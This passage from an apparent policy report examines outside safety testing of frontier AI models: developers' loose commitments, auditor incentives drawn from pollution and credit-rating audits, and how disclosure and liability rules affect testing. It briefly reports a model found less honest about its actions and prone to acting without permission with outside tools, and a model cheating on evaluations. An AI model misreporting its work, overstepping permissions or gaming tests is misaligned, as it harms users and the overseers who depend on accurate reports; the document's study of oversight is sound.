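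The index also has an indicator for outside expert review of a developer's own safety tests and its interpretation of the results, and it found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies. This matters a great deal if developers carry out about two-thirds of the evaluations themselves. The index found no human uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models either. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, so a company that voluntarily runs an expensive kind of test may not repeat it for the next model.

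The four companies with outside testers have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can therefore keep inviting testers while promising less about how it would respond to a bad result.

The evidence comes from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, but someone may still have tested their models. The overall grades, unlike the lists of testers, partly reflect the institute's own views, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

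### Promises with room to skip a test

Most leading developers commit to outside testing in their safety frameworks, but they word the commitments so loosely that they are hard to break. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses a similar phrase, "where appropriate", in its report on how its member companies use outside assessments.

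*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. The framework provides for outside tests only if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing. Even then, the company promises only to "work with" third parties, which need not mean letting them repeat its own tests. OpenAI could therefore release a model that no outsider had tested and still say it had followed its framework.

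Companies have used similar discretion over system cards. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, and described the model as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been reasonable, but each company decided for itself whether the work was necessary.

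A law does not always end such disputes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to do so for its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments of dangers such as loss of control. The accusation is not a court finding, but if it is correct, OpenAI was late with a document that the law required and that cost far less than an outside test.

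### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Two weeks after that accusation, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had been due out in October and was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

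No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, so its decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release, at considerable cost, because of a test. But OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, so the case is stronger evidence that the company will act on findings than that it will invite outsiders to test its models. OpenAI also had more commercial reason to cancel this model than one that endangered only strangers, because the faults would have annoyed paying customers.

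OpenAI also faced the threat of legal restrictions at the time. Florida had sued the company in June and sought its injunction on the day Zeff's report appeared. The White House accord followed a day later. OpenAI might have cancelled the model without that threat, but the timing makes it impossible to tell.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two older industries have longer records of self-regulation than AI. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main trade association of US chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to accept. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and type of business.

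Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business. Once the programme had begun, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. In those years the association did not require outside audits, and a member that neglected the codes had little to fear from it. (It began to require outside certification in the 2000s.)

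This design improves on the White House study by including companies that made no promise and by measuring what the plants emitted instead of what their owners said about their efforts. King and Lenox could do this because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined the programme. No equivalent record exists of how often AI developers let outsiders test their models. The comparison is still imperfect, because members were larger and more visible than non-members and may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Emissions are also a poor measure of progress on the programme's other aims, such as preventing accidents.

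Self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power. The companies that run reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses poorly run companies. The grades can also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

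Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how that pressure failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s, but government rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO.

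INPO's inspectors could see inside the plants, its members faced consequences for poor grades, and a regulator could close a plant that ignored the inspectors. Its members also had unusually little reason to hide problems from one another. Most American power companies then had a local monopoly, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. But an accident at any plant could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

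AI developers have some of these features, since there are few of them and one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all. Embedding evaluators inside the company, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, is closer to an INPO inspection than testing through an API is. But AI developers compete directly for customers, so one that stops to fix a fault may lose business that an electricity company would have kept. The accord also has no penalties, and no American regulator will have a standing requirement for outside audits to enforce until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

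### Growth without law, or under threat of it

Some evidence suggests that outside testing grows without compulsion. OpenAI used outside red-teamers before it promised to. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice but still named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to bring evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes a review of the company's own alignment tests, a kind of check that the index had found at none of the nine companies a few months earlier. The supply of testers is also growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that state-backed AI safety and security institutes have spread to more countries, although it finds that responsible-AI work overall is not keeping pace with the use of AI.

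Other evidence suggests that companies respond to legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The embedded assessments followed a serious incident and came amid lawsuits, state laws and bills in Congress. China had no binding national rules on risks from frontier models in mid-2026, and none of the three Chinese companies in the index reported an outside test.

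The threat of law can't explain the whole pattern. xAI faced much the same American laws as OpenAI but named no outside testers. Mistral also mentioned none, though it is based in the EU, which has gone furthest in regulating these models. The companies that invite testers tend to have the most capable models, many business customers and close press attention, and any of these could matter as much as the law. A developer with weaker models may also see fewer dangers to test for.

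Voluntary testing has become deeper at a few leading developers but has not clearly spread to the rest. The four companies with outside testers in the 2026 index are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four had already earned the point for outside red-teaming in the study that ended in 2024. At least two of them now let outsiders see much more than they did then. None of the other five companies in the index had visibly joined them by June 2026.

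### What the September accord could reveal

The accord offers a new test of both views, but its first deadline does not, because a company can meet it just by signing a contract. It also would not mean much if most of the signatories carried on as before, because five of the six companies that signed in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had already published evidence of outside red-teaming by the end of 2024.

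xAI is the exception, so its conduct will be the most informative. If outsiders test its next major models before release, and it publishes what they found, the accord will have coincided with a real change at a company that had shown little sign of making one. If it hires an auditor and its system cards still name no testers, the accord will have added a contract and little else.

A fair comparison would also include similar companies that did not sign the accord. Suppose that outsiders tested 50% of the signatories' models before the accord and 80% afterwards. If the share at the other companies rose from 20% to 50% over the same period, both groups gained 30 points, and the accord probably made no difference. If that share stayed at 20%, the accord would be a much more likely cause of the signatories' improvement. With only six signatories and perhaps 30 models a year, the result would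 be suggestive at best.

That comparison could show whether the accord changed anything, but not whether the companies were trying to avoid a law. Answering the second question requires the threat of law to change while the accord stays the same, as would happen if Congress overrode state AI laws without requiring audits. If the companies then kept giving outsiders as much time and access as before, the case for voluntary testing would be much stronger. If they cut back, the threat of law was probably a large part of why they had allowed the testing.

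If the law stays as it is, the content of the audits is the best evidence of whether companies seek independent tests voluntarily. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks and the state's other rules. A company preparing only for that requirement would buy a compliance audit and time it for 2028. A company that wanted to find its own faults would start earlier and pay for more than Illinois requires, such as an outside test of each new model before release.

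Outsiders will see these differences only if the companies publish them, because the auditors report their findings to each company's board committee. Wang and colleagues recommend a public report six months after a promise, which in this case would be due at the end of March 2027. For each major model released since the signing, the report would need to state who tested it, for how long and with what access, and whether the company changed or delayed anything as a result.

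## Whether a tester paid by the developer can be trusted

Each company that signed the September accord will choose and pay the auditor that judges its controls. Most other outside testers also depend on the developers they assess, for fees, access or both. Evidence from other industries suggests that this dependence can ruin an audit, even when auditors are qualified and could lose their licences for a false report. It also suggests that changing who appoints, pays and checks the auditors can fix much of the problem.

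### What a tester gains from leniency

A tester gains by writing a more favourable report than the evidence supports if

k × F + E > d × M

F is the profit the tester expects from the developer's future work, and k is how much a lenient report raises the chance of getting that work. E is what the tester saves by doing less testing. On the right, d is the chance that someone shows the report was wrong, and M is what the tester would then lose.

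With invented figures of $1 million for F, 40 percentage points for k and $100,000 for E, a lenient report is worth $500,000 to the tester. If exposure would cost the tester $5 million in business with other clients, it does better by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. The untested model in the earlier example had a 4% chance of causing a disaster. If only a disaster would expose the mistake, the tester's expected loss is at most $200,000, so it gains by being lenient.

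The developer can also shop around for a lenient tester. If each tester has a 10% chance of passing a model that should fail, a developer that can try five of them has a 41% chance of finding one that passes it. Weil expects competition between verifiers to make this worse, because the most lenient would win the repeat business. This can happen without any tester being dishonest, because a developer could choose one whose usual methods happen to miss its model's faults, or agree on a scope that leaves those faults out.

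### Testers who take no fee

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs access to models that only their developers can provide. For a tester like this, F is the value of being invited back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side." Brundage and colleagues describe the same implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put future access at risk. They add that bad publicity after an incident may lead testers to soften their conclusions.

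These accounts describe an incentive, and METR's record offers some evidence that testers can resist it. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol openly described the model's cheating, and OpenAI still signed METR up as an embedded assessor five months later. But outsiders see only what testers publish, so they cannot tell how often testers leave something out.

Testers may also have reasons to exaggerate. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming results about a model's capabilities bring the tester attention and make the developer's product look powerful. Developers can promote such results through the access they give and the findings they feature in system cards. Leicht also warns that some donors fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for evaluations, which makes it easy for opponents to accuse evaluators of creating demand for their own services. He suggests that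 organisations with no stake in the evaluation industry, such as government institutes, should hire the testers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

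Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

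For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the other half kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at some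 plants that had hired their own auditors, which let the researchers compare the two groups.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

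"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Where plants hired their own auditors, only 7% of the auditors' particle readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives.

Plants in the new system also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The size of the difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

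Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished plants. More than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities such as electricity, compared with less than 10% for plants slightly over the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them. The September accord has no such regulator, so a more honest audit might have less effect on an AI developer than it had on a factory.

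The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditor nor an official can choose the match, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### Which change mattered

The plants got all the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, though the researchers had not randomised the bonus. Some auditors became more accurate at plants outside the new system when the colleges had recently repeated their readings.

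Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and report as before. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if plants chose their own auditors. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the measurements.

Evidence from Italy better isolates the effect of who appoints the auditor. Until 2011, mayors could choose who audited their towns' accounts. A reform then replaced their choice with random assignment. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the rest of the reform took effect immediately, but each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term expired. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns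 that had not.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that assigning auditors at random broke their ties to mayors. Towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor, but it also grew with the auditor's expertise. Random assignment could therefore lose some of the benefit if it replaced a biased expert with an independent novice.

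Expertise matters even more in AI testing, where the measurements are much less settled. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how cheating was treated that two honest testers could have reported very different results. A bonus for agreeing with a second tester might lead both to use the most common method, even if it misses things. It would be easier to check whether a tester ran the tests it reported and graded them the way it said.

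### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The issuer of the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of complex securities could hire whichever agency offered the highest rating, and many highly rated securities later collapsed.

Honest mistakes about the housing market could explain some of those ratings, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored the securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of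 the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Neither study is an experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies may have contributed to the results. But together with the Gujarat trial, they make it hard to argue that professional pride alone will keep a paid assessor honest. They also suggest that having a few large, well-known firms is not enough to prevent the problem.

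The reforms that followed mostly still let the client choose whom to hire. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which issuers would pay rating agencies upfront. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay for a disappointing rating, but it could still hire a different agency next time. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 have a similar gap, since both forbid fees that depend on the result but let the developer choose who gets the next contract.

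### The case for letting the seller pay

Having the seller pay can also have advantages. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) models a seller who knows whether a product is good and a buyer who doesn't. When the seller pays for certification, only the seller of a good product has a reason to get it. The buyer can therefore conclude that an uncertified product is bad, even though no one has tested it.

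When the buyer pays, the absence of a test reveals nothing about the product's quality. The certifier also has a reason to keep buyers uncertain, because uncertain buyers will pay more for a test. Suppose a product is worth $100 if it is good and $20 if it is bad, and the seller asks for $60. A buyer who thinks the odds are even would pay up to $20 for a test, while a buyer who is 90% sure the product is good would pay only up to $4. In the model, a certifier that sells to buyers maximises its profit by setting a price that leaves them as uncertain as possible.

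The argument applies to voluntary tests of AI. If good tests were easy to get, customers could suspect a developer that had none of being careless. A legal duty to test would remove that clue, because careless developers would have to buy tests too. Customers would then have to judge developers by their test results, so lenient testers would do more damage.

However, the model assumes that the certifier always reports the truth. Stahl and Strausz acknowledge that capture is a major concern but leave it out because it depends on the details of each market. They conclude that rating agencies should switch to charging investors only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. One of their examples is the car industry, where suppliers request about 80% of the tests on car modules. Faults in a car part show up in use, so a dishonest tester would probably get caught, which means d is high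 in the inequality. It would also be high for a customer-service agent that often gives wrong answers, but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Even if someone else pays the tester, the developer still controls some of the evidence. Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products, used to order its samples from the manufacturers. It now buys them in shops because it found that manufacturers were tampering with the samples. An AI tester can get a released model in much the same way, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

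Reputation gives testers another reason to be honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 of the Gujarat auditors at plants that had hired them directly. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but some were close to the truth. An auditor in the top quarter for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one in the bottom quarter, and its clients had about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think cleaner plants paid for good auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. With so few auditors, the difference in fees could easily be chance. Even if it is real, reputation supported only a few honest auditors in a market where most reports were unreliable.

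Developer funding can also be defended on practical grounds, because someone has to pay for testing and the alternatives have problems too. Donors can lose interest or have political aims. Customers would face the same free-rider problem as developers. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulator-run funds, large business customers and industry-wide levies as other possible sources, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

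A levy would at least be affordable. The earlier estimate for testing 30 models a year was $18 million. If six companies split that equally, each would pay $3 million, or 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales. The money would still come from developers, but no developer could withhold payment from a tester it disliked.

### How the remedies compare

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the tester's calculation.

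| Remedy | Effect on the tester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer no longer pays the tester directly | The developer can still reward leniency if it chooses the tester |
| Random assignment | A lenient report no longer brings in more work (k falls to zero) | It requires several testers with the right skills |
| Loss of licence | Exposure costs more (M rises) | It has little effect if nobody discovers the false report |
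| Cooling-off periods | A job with the developer is no longer an immediate reward (F falls) | They may discourage scarce experts from becoming testers |
| An overseer that repeats some of the work | Exposure is more likely (d rises) | The overseer needs deep access and could be captured too |
| The right to publish | More people can spot a mistake (d rises) | Redactions may remove the evidence they need |
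| An insurer that hires the tester | The tester's client loses money if the report is wrong | The insurer can't lose more than its capital |

In the example, the tester stood to gain $500,000 by being lenient, against an expected loss of $200,000. Doubling the penalty to $10 million would raise the expected loss to only $400,000, so the tester would still gain by being lenient. Random assignment with pooled fees would cut the gain from leniency to the $100,000 saved on testing, which is less than the original expected loss, so the tester would do better to be honest. Repeating one audit in five would also be enough if the second team always found the fault, because the expected loss would rise to at least $1 million. If the second team found the fault only one time in ten, repeat audits would add just $100,000 to the expected loss, and leniency would still be profitable.

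This supports appointing auditors independently and checking their work, as Gujarat did, and relying less on the threat of losing a licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry.

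Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had around 40 audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in safety evaluations of frontier AI. Most of the private groups focus on one kind of risk, so a draw from all of them could send biosecurity experts to study deception. A panel could instead draw from the qualified testers for each subject and appoint them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for industries where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

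### The auditors due by 31 December

The September accord includes none of these protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements for auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which could also get more work or influence if audits became common. Anyone can check whether the accord defines independence, so these interests are less a reason to doubt the criticism than to look carefully at the solutions each critic prefers.

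Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. The reviews would make bad audits more likely to be exposed. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and Gujarat's experience shows that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence may achieve little under that arrangement.

The six signatories could copy the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. If each audit cost $1 million, they could together put $7 million into a shared fund, have an outside body assign the auditors, and pay for a second team to repeat one audit chosen at random. Each audit would have a one-in-six chance of being repeated, close to the 20% in Gujarat. The repeat would add about $170,000 to each company's bill. The companies would also have to agree in advance on what the auditors could see, since even an independently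 appointed auditor can do little without access.

There may be too little time to set this up before the deadline, but companies could include some protections in their first contracts. A fixed term of several years would prevent a company from dismissing its auditor after one bad report. Banning the auditor from selling the company other services would remove a reward that can be larger than the audit fee. In Gujarat, auditors also competed for environmental consulting work. Plants that hired consultants paid them an average of 34,000 rupees, compared with about 23,000 for an audit.

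The companies could also publish the auditor's name and fee and the scope of the audit, and explain any later change of auditor. American public companies already have to report when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. A similar rule for AI audits would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

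## Whether liability and disclosure duties make companies look for faults

If a company hires an honest auditor and the result is bad, customers may leave, and anyone who later sues can use the result to show that the company knew about the danger. The company can avoid these problems by fixing every fault its testers find, or by not testing at all. Supporters of liability and compulsory disclosure expect them to make companies fix faults, but economists have shown that some versions of these rules discourage testing.

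### When silence gives a company away

*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) presents an argument, credited to the economist Sanford Grossman, that companies with good products will disclose their results without any legal duty. In a simple example, product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own quality and can prove it. If no company disclosed, every product would sell at the price of one with average quality, 50. Companies above 50 would therefore gain by disclosing. The average among the silent companies would then fall to 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until only the worst company had nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers could then assume that any silent company had the worst product.

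This fails if some companies don't know their own quality. Golding considers tests that are sometimes inconclusive, so a company with a bad result can pretend to have learned nothing, or claim that it never ran the test. Buyers can't tell it from a company that really doesn't know, so they offer both the same price. By Golding's formula, if a quarter of companies don't know their quality, the worst third of those that do know will stay silent. If only 1% don't know, the worst 9% of the others will still stay silent.

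AI developers can easily hide bad test results by not publishing them, because there are other plausible reasons for silence. A developer that publishes nothing about whether its model could help with biological weapons may have had a bad result, but it may also have found no tester or run out of time. Honest tests of AI are also often inconclusive, as METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

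### How a duty to publish can discourage tests

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can choose whether to test their products. Each company makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product will do, but can pay for a test to find out. The test costs some companies more than others. Buyers know how likely each level of harm is, but can't see whether a company has tested. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes its result only when the harm is lower than buyers would otherwise assume.

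For example, suppose 100 people might each buy one unit of a product, and the most they would pay for a harmless one ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The product costs nothing to make. It does each buyer either no harm or harm worth 40, with equal probability, and the company is not liable. People buy if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect. If they expect harm e, the company earns most by charging half of (100 − e), and

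profit = ((100 − e) ÷ 2)²

| What buyers believe about the harm | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 on average, because nobody knows | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 |

If the company must publish its result, testing gives it an even chance of earning 2,500 or 900, for an average of 1,700. It would earn 1,600 without the test, so the test is worth 100.

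If the company may hide a bad result, it earns 2,500 after a good result, which is 900 more than an untested company, and the same as an untested company after a bad one. Half of results are good, so the test is worth 450 if buyers assume average harm when they hear nothing. The test is worth more if buyers are suspicious, because a silent company then earns less. If buyers assume the worst, the test is worth 800.

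If the product sold at cost, which here is zero, the test would be worth 200 to society whether the result was good or bad. After a good result, people who value the product at between 0 and 20 would buy it when they otherwise would not have. After a bad one, people who value it at between 20 and 40 would avoid a purchase that would have left them worse off. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when companies must publish their test results and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the company as to society.

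Suppose the test costs 150. A company that must publish the results will skip it, although society would gain 50 from it, while a company that may hide bad results will run it. In this case, the duty to publish leaves buyers with less information.

Voluntary disclosure can also lead buyers to choose a dangerous product unknowingly and companies to spend too much on testing. In Golding's model, companies never test too little and sometimes test too much. In the example, a test costs 600 but is worth only 200 to society. If buyers expect nobody to test, the test is worth 450 to a company, so none runs it. If buyers expect every company to test, they think so badly of one that stays silent that the test is worth 800 to a company, and all of them run it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, depending on the costs of testing and the harms involved.

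### When a company would refuse a free test

Besides the cost of a test, a company might decline to run it because it would have to disclose the results. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

A duty to publish test results can discourage a developer from testing. Suppose a public agency thinks a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault and would pay $10 million for it untested. The agency would pay $10.5 million if the model passed a test and nothing if it failed. If the developer had to publish the result, testing would bring in an average of $8.4 million, so the developer would do better not to test, even if the test were free.

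If the developer could hide a failure, and the agency expected it not to test, the developer could test secretly and earn $10.4 million on average. But the agency could work this out. Because the test is free, it would assume that any developer without a good result had a bad one, and would pay that developer nothing. The developer would then have to test and show the result, earning $8.4 million on average. Under compulsory disclosure, the agency has no reason to suspect a developer without a result of hiding a failure, because it knows the developer would have avoided the test.

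AI developers are in a similar position when customers already trust them. If everyone assumes a model is safe, a good test result can add little to its sales, but a bad one could reduce them sharply. A new company that buyers distrust has more to gain from testing.

### How liability changes the value of a test

Polinsky and Shavell then suppose that companies are liable for harm to their customers. Under a negligence rule, each company takes reasonable care in making the product and so owes no damages. Buyers still bear the remaining harm, so the results are the same as without liability.

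Under strict liability, the company compensates every buyer it harms. Buyers then have no reason to care how dangerous the product is, so a duty to publish test results does not affect sales. The company still has a reason to test, because it pays for the harm and can set a better price if it knows how large the harm will be. In the example, the test is worth 100 to the company whether or not it has to publish the results.

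This result assumes that victims recover everything they lose. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, point out that victims usually pay their own legal costs and may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Buyers who expect to bear some of the loss want to know about the danger, so a company can still lose sales by publishing a bad result.

Many victims of an AI system would not be its customers. If the harm in the example fell on strangers and the company was not liable, the company would earn 2,500 whether the product was dangerous or not. Buyers would have no financial reason to ask for a test, and the company would have none to run one. Strict liability would make the test worth 100 again, as long as every victim claimed compensation and the company could pay.

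If victims claimed only a quarter of the time, the company would expect to pay either nothing or 10 per unit, and the test would be worth only about 6. A company that pays for a quarter of the harm gets a sixteenth of the benefit from the test, because it has less at stake and changes its price less in response to what it learns.

| Who suffers the harm | Legal rule | What the test is worth to the company |
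|---|---|---|
| Buyers | No liability, results must be published | 100 |
| Buyers | No liability, bad results may be hidden | 450 to 800 |
| Buyers | Strict liability, with every victim fully compensated | 100 |
| Strangers | No liability | 0 |
| Strangers | Strict liability, with every victim fully compensated | 100 |
| Strangers | Strict liability, with one victim in four claiming | About 6 |

Under strict liability, the company still would not buy a test that costs 150. But in these examples, the company can use the result only to set its price. AI developers can often use a result to fix the model, as OpenAI did within one business day when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Suppose the company could remove the harm for 300 once a test had located the fault. It would then earn 2,200 after a bad result instead of 900, and the test would be worth 750 even if the company had to publish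 everything. A duty to publish should therefore discourage tests mainly for faults that developers can't fix cheaply. A model's skill at finding software flaws may be one such fault, since it can help attackers as well as defenders.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) studies companies that use what they learn to choose their precautions. It summarises earlier work, including Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which found that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as society would want. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider only the precautions a company took or also whether it tried to find out about the danger.

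But Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can remove the incentive to learn about a risk. Suppose a developer's premium would be $2 million if a test showed its model was safe, $18 million if the test showed it was dangerous, and $10 million without a test, with both results equally likely. A cautious developer might skip the test and pay $10 million for certain, unless testing would help it reduce the risk. This is a problem for compulsory insurance if insurers charge only the average price for untested models. Weil's surcharge for unclear risks would help. If developers had to pay $15 million to insure an untested model, they would save $5 million on average by testing it.

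### Making the test compulsory as well

A duty to publish can't discourage tests that the law already requires. If the company in the example had to run the test at a cost of 150, it could not protect itself by staying ignorant, and buyers would learn the result. Society would gain 50 if the product sold at cost. If the test cost 250, society would lose 50. Golding likewise finds that compulsory testing can do more harm than good. In his model, compulsory testing helps mainly because companies make better products when they know the products will be tested.

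Regulators also have to choose which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, which must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A company could pass the required tests and still avoid others that might reveal faults. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem for the largest developers by letting independent verifiers propose the methods and giving them continuing access.

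California's SB 53 combines a duty to publish with optional outside testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this combination gives companies less reason to test than voluntary disclosure would. The law does let customers see which developers used no outside assessors, and customers could put pressure on those developers, but those who don't expect to be harmed themselves have little reason to do so.

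*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) shows that stricter enforcement of disclosure rules can also reduce testing. A company that expects an inspector to find its hidden results gains less from running tests. Suppose few companies in the earlier example test, so buyers assume average harm when a company discloses nothing. If an inspector exposed half of all hidden results, the test would be worth 275 instead of 450, even without a fine. Dahm and colleagues add that buyers trust a company more when an inspector has looked for hidden results and found none, which makes not testing more attractive. They conclude that tougher monitoring can be harmful even when it costs nothing.

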